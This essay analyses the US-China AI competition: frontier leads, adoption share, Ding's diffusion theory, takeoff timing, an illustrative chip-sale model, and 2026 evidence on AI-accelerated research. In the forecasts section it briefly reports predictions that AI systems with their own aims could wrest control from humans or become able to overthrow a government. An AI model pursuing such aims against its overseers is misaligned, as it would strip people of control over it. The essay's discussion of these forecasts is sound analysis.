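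A rival state could also turn to theft or sabotage, which are less drastic than military strikes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect all three, and they doubt that AI companies can currently stop a state from stealing a model. The same warning is a large part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He wrote that Chinese spies could easily get into American laboratories, and that China could use a stolen copy of an automated researcher to begin its own rapid self-improvement. His prediction of American dominance therefore depends on much better security.

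Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. It might do so once it exists, but while it is still growing, the weaker side can expect its position to get worse every month and may prefer to fight or sabotage early. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis even when the fear is unjustified. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, consider the belief in an enduring first-mover advantage dangerous in itself. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against whatever AI-enabled forces its rivals build.

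Aschenbrenner answers that a close race would be worse. The United States could pause for six months to make sure its systems were safe if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. Anthropic similarly argues that companies feel more pressure to release models without proper testing when a competitor is close behind. This is a good reason to want a longer lead, but it doesn't show that a rival would let the lead grow without responding.

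The frontier is still important. Governments would only try to steal or sabotage the most capable models if they expected those models to matter.

### A race without a finish line

Graylin disputes the idea that one country can win. He argues that AI develops continuously and that no threshold gives the first country to cross it permanent power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and he expects a lead in AI to disappear as rivals copy it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the loser of a race to superintelligence could keep working, so the winner could make its victory permanent only by conquering the loser, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think anyone who wants that kind of victory should say so openly.

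The objection that there is no finish line counts only against Aschenbrenner's position, because Anthropic agrees with it and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". Aschenbrenner can reply that AI, unlike the atomic bomb, helps to build its successors. If progress were ten times faster, a four-year monopoly would allow as much progress as 40 ordinary years.

But the nuclear case also shows that a country with an advantage may not use it. Washington did not take up Russell's proposal, and the Soviet Union got its bomb. An American president with a temporary monopoly on superintelligence would face a similar choice, and Graylin thinks the advantage could vanish within weeks or months unless the president ordered an all-out attack with an untested system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the possibility that a decisive advantage depends on how far ahead a country is rather than on reaching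 any particular level of AI. In that case, building superintelligence first would achieve little if the second country were close behind.

Rivals have often been close behind in AI. OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson explain that the release itself showed competitors the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. They also note that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Anthropic is betting that the American lead in AI can rest on chips in the same way, once the US government closes the loopholes in its export controls.

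### What happens to the installed base

A country that is far behind in AI could keep its customers and still lose the wider contest. Supplying half the world's chatbots would do it little good if a rival could shut down its power grid or defeat its army. The argument that superintelligence would make market share irrelevant therefore depends on the strong claim that it would give the leader this kind of power. If nuclear deterrence holds and the gap is only months, market share still matters.

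The better model might win those customers anyway, as Anthropic expects. Anthropic notes that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. Easy switching between models makes a win for the better model more likely. Graylin cites data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

The same data show that a company with the best model can quickly lose its customers again. Graylin describes AI models as a commodity. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 were within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much. He adds that a small Qwen model running on an iPhone performs about as well as the best models did a year earlier. Arbel and Tokson point out that users also care about speed, style and reliability, and that a chip shortage has forced Chinese laboratories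 to become efficient.

How much customers will pay for a better model depends on what they want it to do. A lawyer in Nairobi who needs a summary of a contract may see no difference between the best model and a year-old one. An intelligence agency searching for a flaw that nobody else has found needs the best model available, and so does a laboratory using AI to design its next model. Those two customers might account for a tiny part of the world's tokens, so their choice of which country's models to use would barely affect market share.

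## The case that use at home matters more than either

A country can build the best models or sell AI worldwide and still benefit little from it in its own factories and offices. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that use at home decides which nation becomes the leading economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and combines well with other inventions, as Drezner, Wei and colleagues explain in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy.

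General-purpose technologies raise productivity slowly, because a business usually has to change how it works before it gains much. Engineers have to adapt the technology to each trade. Ding therefore gives most weight to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that give large numbers of ordinary engineers a working knowledge of the technology. A country with this infrastructure can overtake the country that invented the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes his forecast that a change of economic leadership between the United States and China would depend mainly on their success in "diffusing AI throughout their economies over many decades".

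In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) explains that the book argues against an older theory, which holds that economic leadership goes to the country that dominates a few fast-growing new industries. The adoption-first view partly resembles that theory, since it treats one industry's sales as a source of national power.

A country's AI models can be popular abroad without AI being widely used at home. By mid-2025, developers were downloading more Chinese models than any other country's from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but Microsoft estimated that only 16.3 percent of people in China used a generative AI product that year, The Wire China (2026) reported. A country can also use AI that it didn't build. Airbnb, the American home-rental company, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China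 AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That adds to China's adoption share, but any productivity gain goes to an American company.

Ding would not think it important where an AI model was developed. In his 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

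### Three industrial revolutions

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributed Britain's rise to the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanization through its whole economy, which the Netherlands and France didn't match. Popular accounts instead give much of the credit to cotton mills. Mechanics' institutes taught engineering in night lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

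In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and the leading chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used in one industry after another. They also spread basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did.

Japan is his third case. It dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and on the older theory it should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, helped by new computer science degrees, and American productivity took off in the 1990s. Early leadership in an industry and skill at spreading its technology often go together, so Japan is a useful case because it had only the first.

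David Kang, one of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, doubts that computers explain Japan's failure to match the American economy. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person, and its governments avoided reforms for decades. China has four times America's population and can match its economy with a quarter of its income per person. Ding answered that he measures power by size and efficiency together. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person reached 85 percent of the American level. China's economy is now about 65 percent of the size of America's, with far lower output per person.

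Multiplying the two percentages puts Japan at its peak at about 60 percent of the American level and China today at about 10. That may be a fair way to compare productive economies, but as a measure of power it makes today's China a much weaker rival than Japan was in 1990, when Japan was an American ally and wasn't building a navy to challenge the American one. Kang's point about reform also stands, since Ding's reply didn't address it. The Japanese case shows that leading in electronics wasn't enough, but it is less clear that slow computerization held Japan back.

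Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book addresses the narrow question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. He doesn't offer a complete account of why Britain became a great power.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) applies the theory to China. Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit if it produces new technology well but spreads it poorly. His precedent, described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, is the Soviet Union. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country. A comparison of nine fields of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations but worst at adopting them across the economy. American officials who relied on counts of its scientists and its research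 spending badly overestimated it.

To test for a similar gap in China, Ding took the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, and sorted its indicators into two groups. One measures innovation, for instance by the quality of a country's top three universities and the research budgets of its top three firms. The other measures diffusion, for instance by how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world ranks, so that a lower number is better:

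| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

The two countries were almost level on innovation but about 20 places apart on diffusion. By this method, the United States also has a deficit, though a smaller one. Averaging ranks also hides the size of the underlying differences, and the result depends on how the indicators are grouped.

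Ding gave the senators other evidence that supported the same conclusion. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. He also counted universities that could train ordinary AI engineers, requiring only that they have at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met that standard, compared with 29 in China.

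Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and some things have changed since. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. By 2024, according to CSIS, China had about 2 million factory robots in operation and the United States fewer than 400,000, so China has more even per person. Ding also testified that Chinese language models were years behind, about 16 months before DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1. But that mistake was about innovation. If China invents more than Ding thought while spreading technology no faster, its deficit is larger than he estimated. CSIS still finds China's use of cloud computing relatively low, which matters because many firms get their AI through the cloud.

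### The reply to Anthropic

Two weeks after Anthropic published its scenarios for 2028, Ding answered in his newsletter, ChinAI. He objected first to the idea that the next two years will settle the competition. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved the date to 2028. Ding wrote that people in AI governance had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away.

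A one-year slip in a forecast is weak evidence about when the technology will arrive. Ding's better argument is that even if a laboratory finishes such a system in 2028, it may not change the balance of national power until a decade or more later. Over that longer period, he argues, the drawbacks of American export controls grow, because the controls give China time and reason to build its own advanced chips.

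Ding also disputed Anthropic's claim that armed forces could field new AI capabilities within weeks. Anthropic had relied on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers have cut the cycle of building and testing weapons to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in the drones used there. His research found that electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons.

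The two sides are partly talking about different uses of AI. A drone unit can load new software in a week, but an army that wants AI to run its supply system has to change its records, its training and its chain of command. Ding's timetable fits the supply system much better than the drone software, and it hardly fits cyberattacks at all.

He also rejected Anthropic's assumption that China would put equally good models to use faster than the United States. He said that China's rate of cloud adoption is half of America's, and that a forthcoming paper of his finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. Graylin's evidence about slow certification at the Pentagon supports the opposite view, since an army could have close ties to industry and still take a year to approve a model.

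Ding told the Senate that his argument is limited to economic growth, and that it may be right to put innovation first for military power, control of supply chains and national prestige. So someone who fears a sudden military breakthrough can accept his whole account of the industrial revolutions and still want their country to have the best model. Ding answers that a military may be the first to field an advanced system yet fail to spread it through its units.

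### Objections to the theory

The political scientist Daniel Drezner objected in Asia Policy that the theory works only in hindsight. He argued that nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and that politicians won't plan for a payoff that is decades away. Ding replied that researchers can spot likely candidates early by counting how many kinds of patents mention a technology. He said his job was to find the answer and left it to politicians to use it.

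Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in Drezner and colleagues, raise a harder problem for anyone applying the theory to China. They wanted Ding to say in advance which institutions spread a technology well, instead of inferring from the spread that the institutions must have been good. Ding conceded that he hadn't specified them. He said the institutions changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, but they still widened the supply of engineers. He suggested that decentralized systems may do this better. Without a firmer answer, it would be hard to use the theory to predict a Chinese success, even if it would be easy to explain one afterwards.

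Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI is a special case, because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. This question is a more serious challenge to Ding's theory than the others. In that theory, countries differ mainly in how many people can put a new technology to work. Unlike electricity, an AI system that can do an engineer's job can help a company adopt it by connecting databases, rewriting old software and teaching staff. If such systems become cheap, the gap between 159 universities and 29 will matter much less, and a country's access to the best models and to enough chips will matter more.

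Ding's response in the journal didn't address this, but in ChinAI he conceded that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern. In reply, he pointed to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Their main job became designing the conditions AI agents worked in and building ways to check on them. Ding asked readers to imagine the whole economy or the armed forces going through the same adjustment.

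One reader who admired the book commented that Ding was still dismissing the possibility of rapid improvement. The OpenAI example supports that reader at least as much as it supports Ding, since three people built a product and the weekly cleanup didn't last. But OpenAI's engineers could reorganize their work whenever they liked. A hospital or a ministry needs approvals, new contracts and someone to take responsibility for mistakes, and better AI removes few of those delays. Ding's history remains a good guide to AI if diffusion depends mostly on rules and organization, but it applies less the more diffusion depends on skills.

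### How much firms and governments use AI

The historian Victor Seow asked in the same roundtable what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. In American statistics, the measured rate of AI use depends on the question asked. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses in a Census Bureau survey said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said so by late 2025. The figure jumped when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. On the new question, it rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

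Large firms use AI more than smaller ones. Willison calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the share using it had reached 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. Differences between industries matter more for Ding's theory, which requires a technology to spread across the economy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of information businesses used AI in May 2026, but only about 14 percent of retailers did.

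Workers adopted AI faster than their employers. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work by November 2025. But firms often used it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census data, found that 57 percent of the businesses with AI applied it to three functions or fewer, out of a list that ran from marketing to research.

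So far the economic effect has been small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. These results are consistent with the early years of Ding's long lag, but also with a disappointing technology. The survey predates the much stronger models of late 2026.

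For China, the surveys contradict one another. CSIS compared three of them:

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use in organizations | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

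Microsoft reports a much higher rate of AI use in the United States than in China, but because China has more people, the rates imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. China Innovation Watch reports far more Chinese users, saying that 602 million people, or 42.8 percent of the population, had used generative AI in the six months to December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. It gives a rate of 54.6 percent for American working-age adults. AI use is hard to measure partly because, as The Wire China notes, nobody can easily count the people who use adapted versions of Chinese open-weight models.

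The figures for individuals support Ding's view that the United States is ahead. But the surveys of organizations don't show a Chinese deficit, and China more than doubled its users in a year, which is not slow adoption. Fortune (2026) described China in May as a testing ground for mass use of AI, which businesses as well as consumers had taken up quickly. China may also benefit most in the areas where Ding's indicators are oldest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots, and China has more factories and robots to put it into.

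Evidence about public institutions is thinner. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race* reports that many Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of their release, to sort pathology slides and write discharge summaries. It expected American hospitals to still be working through pilots and privacy reviews. The Chinese rollout was much faster than Ding's history would suggest. But a hospital can install a model without changing how its staff work, and on Ding's theory it gains little until staff know how to use the model and managers have reorganized the work around it.

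## How soon and how suddenly transformative AI arrives

Ding studies technologies that took decades to pay off, while Aschenbrenner expected the most important events to be over within a few years. Each man's advice is of little use if the other is right about timing. The adoption-first view also depends on timing, because foreign customers are worth more the longer they stay.

Sam Winter-Levy found this split in late 2024, when he interviewed dozens of people in companies, universities and governments about American AI exports. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, he sorted their views into three strategies: control, diffusion (here meaning selling AI abroad, not spreading it at home) and leverage.

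Supporters of control would share the best chips, the largest computing clusters and the weights of frontier models only with close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and not with India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. They worry that a Gulf government could steal models from an American data center on its territory, or seize the whole site if it thought a breakthrough was close, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Few governments would risk a break with Washington over AI that is only as capable as a chatbot, so this fear makes most sense to people who expect far more powerful AI soon.

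Supporters of diffusion want to sell quickly while China has too few advanced chips to export many. Many of these supporters are American companies with products to sell, and others are analysts who expect powerful AI to arrive slowly. Supporters of leverage would also sell, but they would ask for something besides money, such as stricter data center security or a break with Huawei.

Winter-Levy did not give a forecast with the leverage strategy, but it seems to depend on transformative AI arriving neither very soon nor decades from now. Negotiations are slow, and Microsoft complained about how long it took to get licenses for its partnership with the Emirati company G42. If AI transforms the world in 2027, few such deals will be finished in time. By 2045, China may make enough chips that nobody needs to make concessions for American ones.

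Winter-Levy wrote that supporters of the other two strategies often differ on a key assumption about how soon and how quickly AI will advance. Those who expect an abrupt breakthrough soon may try anything that holds a rival back, even briefly, while those who expect AI to spread over decades ask what the delay would achieve.

### Four combinations of date and speed

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. When it begins and how long it lasts are separate questions. It might begin in 2028 or 2045, and it might last a few months or many years.

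A frontier lead is worth most if takeoff is early and abrupt. Today's leading laboratories would probably still be in front, and a few months could separate a country with superintelligence from one without it. If anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, this is the most likely way it would happen. A country's share of global adoption would bring in revenue for two or three years, after which those customers would matter much less.

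Adoption share matters most if takeoff is early but gradual. In this scenario, AI could do most expert work by 2028, but a shortage of chips, electricity or experiments would keep it from going far beyond that for a decade or two. Companies and ministries would be choosing suppliers for a technology that already did much of their work, and many of those choices would last. A lead of a few months would help win customers and might bring some advantage in cyber operations, but rivals would have similar systems for most of the period.

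If takeoff comes late but abruptly, the lead of 2026 is almost irrelevant. Three months gained or lost now would make little difference in 2040, when the result would depend on who had the most chips, power plants and researchers. Adoption share could help to pay for those before takeoff, but would lose most of its value once takeoff began. The leader might also have changed by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the first transformative AI will very likely be American if AI research is fully automated by 2027. If that happens in 2035, the note gives China a substantial chance of being in front, and by 2045 it considers the two countries about equally likely to lead.

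Ding describes a world in which transformative AI arrives late and gradually. In that world, a nation's share of global adoption stays valuable for decades, domestic use probably matters even more, and a lead of a few months brings little except prestige and some early sales.

These four cases aren't equally likely, because an early takeoff is more likely to be abrupt. Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and software is both the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will automate. Second, if each improvement turns out to be hard and expensive to find, AI will both arrive later and advance more slowly. So most people in this debate expect AI to arrive either soon and suddenly or late and slowly, and it is easy to miss that it could also arrive soon and slowly or late and suddenly.

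### One sale, with invented numbers

Suppose a foreign cloud company wants to buy a batch of scarce American chips, and the sale would increase America's adoption share but shorten its frontier lead. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, compares the two effects:

benefit = s·T + (1 − f)·D

cost = f·m·v

Here T is the number of years until transformative AI arrives, and f is the chance that takeoff is abrupt. The extra share is worth s in each year before arrival. If takeoff is gradual, the customers stay and the share has a further lasting value, D. The sale costs m months of lead, and each month is worth v if takeoff is abrupt and nothing if it is gradual. With s = 1, D = 20, m = 3 and v = 10, the results are:

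| Years to arrival (T) | Chance of abrupt takeoff (f) | Benefit of the sale | Cost of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 11 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 21 | 3 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 22 | 18 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 32 | 3 |

An official should refuse this sale only if they expect transformative AI to arrive soon and probably abruptly. The sale does more harm than good if the chance of an abrupt takeoff (f) exceeds 0.46 when arrival is three years away, or 0.68 when it is 14 years away.

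The balance improves by 36 points from the top row to the bottom row. The later date accounts for 11 of those points, and the lower chance of an abrupt takeoff accounts for the other 25. With these numbers, how suddenly AI takes off matters more than how soon it arrives, although public debate is mostly about dates.

The result also depends heavily on v, so two people who agree about timing can still disagree about the sale. Aschenbrenner would value a month of lead at far more than 10. At v = 100 and three years to arrival, the sale is a mistake if the chance of an abrupt takeoff is above about 7 percent. Graylin, who expects rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, might choose v = 1, and then the sale isn't a loss whatever the chance of an abrupt takeoff.

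### Forecasts in November 2026

When Dwarkesh Patel argued with Jensen Huang about chip sales in April 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He still opposed selling advanced chips to China, so a person can hold that position without expecting superintelligence very soon. Seven months later, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

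Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In autumn 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that current systems can prove things but show very little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replied that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI laboratory mostly wants a method that trains a better model, and it can measure whether the method works.

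Patel is right that AI research has a measurable goal, but measuring progress takes more computing power than checking a mathematical proof, because some training recipes can only be evaluated in a large, expensive run. Aschenbrenner also considered the shortage of chips for such experiments the main bottleneck.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could do all white-collar jobs, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. He expects automated research to come first. If he is right, takeoff could begin while most hospitals and ministries are still using AI for a few narrow tasks.

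On November 27, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a much later forecast in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

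They disagree mainly about whether such an explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could go very far with a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years.

One technical reason for doubt is that some improvements in training methods bring large gains only on large amounts of hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If much past software progress depended on ever larger runs, progress would slow when the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks it makes little difference, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few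 months, and the size of their runs doesn't change enough in that time to distort the figures much.

Other forecasters are closer to Kokotajlo. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

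Suppose that, in the invented example, AI takes off either abruptly in three years or gradually in 14. The sale loses 27 points in the abrupt case and gains 34 in the gradual one, so it is worth making if the chance of the abrupt case is below about 56 percent. Erdil's 20 percent clearly favors the sale, while Kokotajlo's "over 50 percent" is close to the threshold.

Kokotajlo expects that unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will lose control within a couple of years to AI systems with their own aims. On this view, a month's lead would help the United States only if it used the time to be more careful. He and Erdil agreed that Washington should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty.

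### How much AI contributes to AI research

The chance of an abrupt takeoff depends partly on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the doubled pace cited earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reached this figure after a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

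The doubling is uncertain. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories reduced the estimate to 1.4, Lorica notes. The tests also favor tasks with clear answers. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of it.

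But that judgment doesn't look like wishful thinking, because the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. The team also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

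AI companies are quickly handing work to AI, according to their own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Patel recounts that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. But AI's share of the work can rise quickly while people still do the last and hardest parts, and spending on agents measures how much they are used rather than what they accomplish.

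In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that AI assistance may have had little to do with the faster improvement of Anthropic's models in late 2025. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models such as o1, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. The speedup at Anthropic was of similar size, so perhaps the company got the same benefit from the same training method a year later.

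Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support, since it also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The public data fit nostalgebraist's account about as well as METR's. METR saw private data that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a reason to lean toward METR's view but not to be sure of it.

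### The jump in pretraining

On November 22, OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence, its record of *pretraining loss*. Laboratories begin building a model by training it to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants laboratories to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

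At METR, Cotra, Denain and a colleague fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. By this fit, the models' predictions improved more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years.

But the earlier years show that loss is a poor measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The models still became far more useful in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed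 Limit*). Anthropic's chief science officer expressed the same reservation about loss when he published his company's loss curve on December 4 (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, with loss breaking sharply from its trend while two broader indexes of capability didn't. To explain this, METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

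The dates also fit gw's proposed explanation, a backlog of human research. OpenAI's improved base model appeared around March 2026, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for one very large training run of three or four months. If gw is right, the backlog will run out and the line should flatten in 2027, but if AI is finding the improvements, the line should stay steep or get steeper. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. Until then, the loss data are better evidence that powerful AI may arrive soon than that it will take off abruptly.

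### Policies that could take effect in time

Some skeptics of American chip policy argue that policy on chip production will come too late if AI takes off soon and will matter little if it develops slowly. Chip factories take years to build, and TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about five years from announcement to production. If AI takes off by 2028, the world will therefore have to rely on factories that already exist or are nearly finished. If AI develops gradually over decades, the skeptics expect chips and models to spread to wherever people can earn most from them, and growth to go to the countries that use AI best.

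Defenders of the controls reply that this skips the years between now and roughly 2035. Restrictions on finished chips also take effect much faster than factories do. A buyer needs perhaps six to twelve months to obtain and install a shipment, and another six to eighteen to develop and train a model on it. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer and would begin to affect Chinese models around 2030. Policymakers also cannot treat owning chips and using AI separately, because a country with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many AI agents, even if its models are no better.

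The defenders are right about finished chips, although smuggling and rented data centers weaken the effect. The skeptics' point still holds for new factories, which can't determine the outcome of a takeoff in 2028. The invented example is also wrong to treat the months of lead lost as fixed, because they depend on the delays. On Patel's shortest forecast, a sale made in December 2026 would give away almost no lead, because the buyer couldn't train anything on the chips before takeoff. Such a sale does the most harm if takeoff is a few years away, late enough for the buyer to use the chips but early enough that the lost months still matter.

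Forethought recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much an effort could change the outcome if that date were correct. It calls the second factor leverage, a different sense of the word from Winter-Levy's. The note is about efforts to make AI go well for humanity, but a government could use the same method. Building up foreign customers takes years, so it helps mainly if AI arrives late. Better security at American laboratories would help soonest in an early takeoff, when a stolen model could erase the lead at once. An official who accepts Erdil's 20 percent could reasonably approve most chip sales and still treat that security as urgent.

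## How long a lead at the frontier lasts

Estimates made in 2026 put Chinese AI models between about five weeks and a year behind American ones. A five-week lead would matter little to most users, since a ministry or an army takes longer than that to install a new model. A year's lead that kept growing might eventually matter as much as Aschenbrenner thinks. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

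### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the lead by taking the best Chinese model, finding the first American model that scored as well, and counting the months between their releases. A single test would reward one narrow skill, so they combine many tests into an index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates both how hard each test is and how able each model is. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index with fixed weights. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems.

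Governments also run their own tests. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gave nine tests in five fields to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It analyzed the results with a formula from educational testing:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the abilities of American and Chinese models over time.

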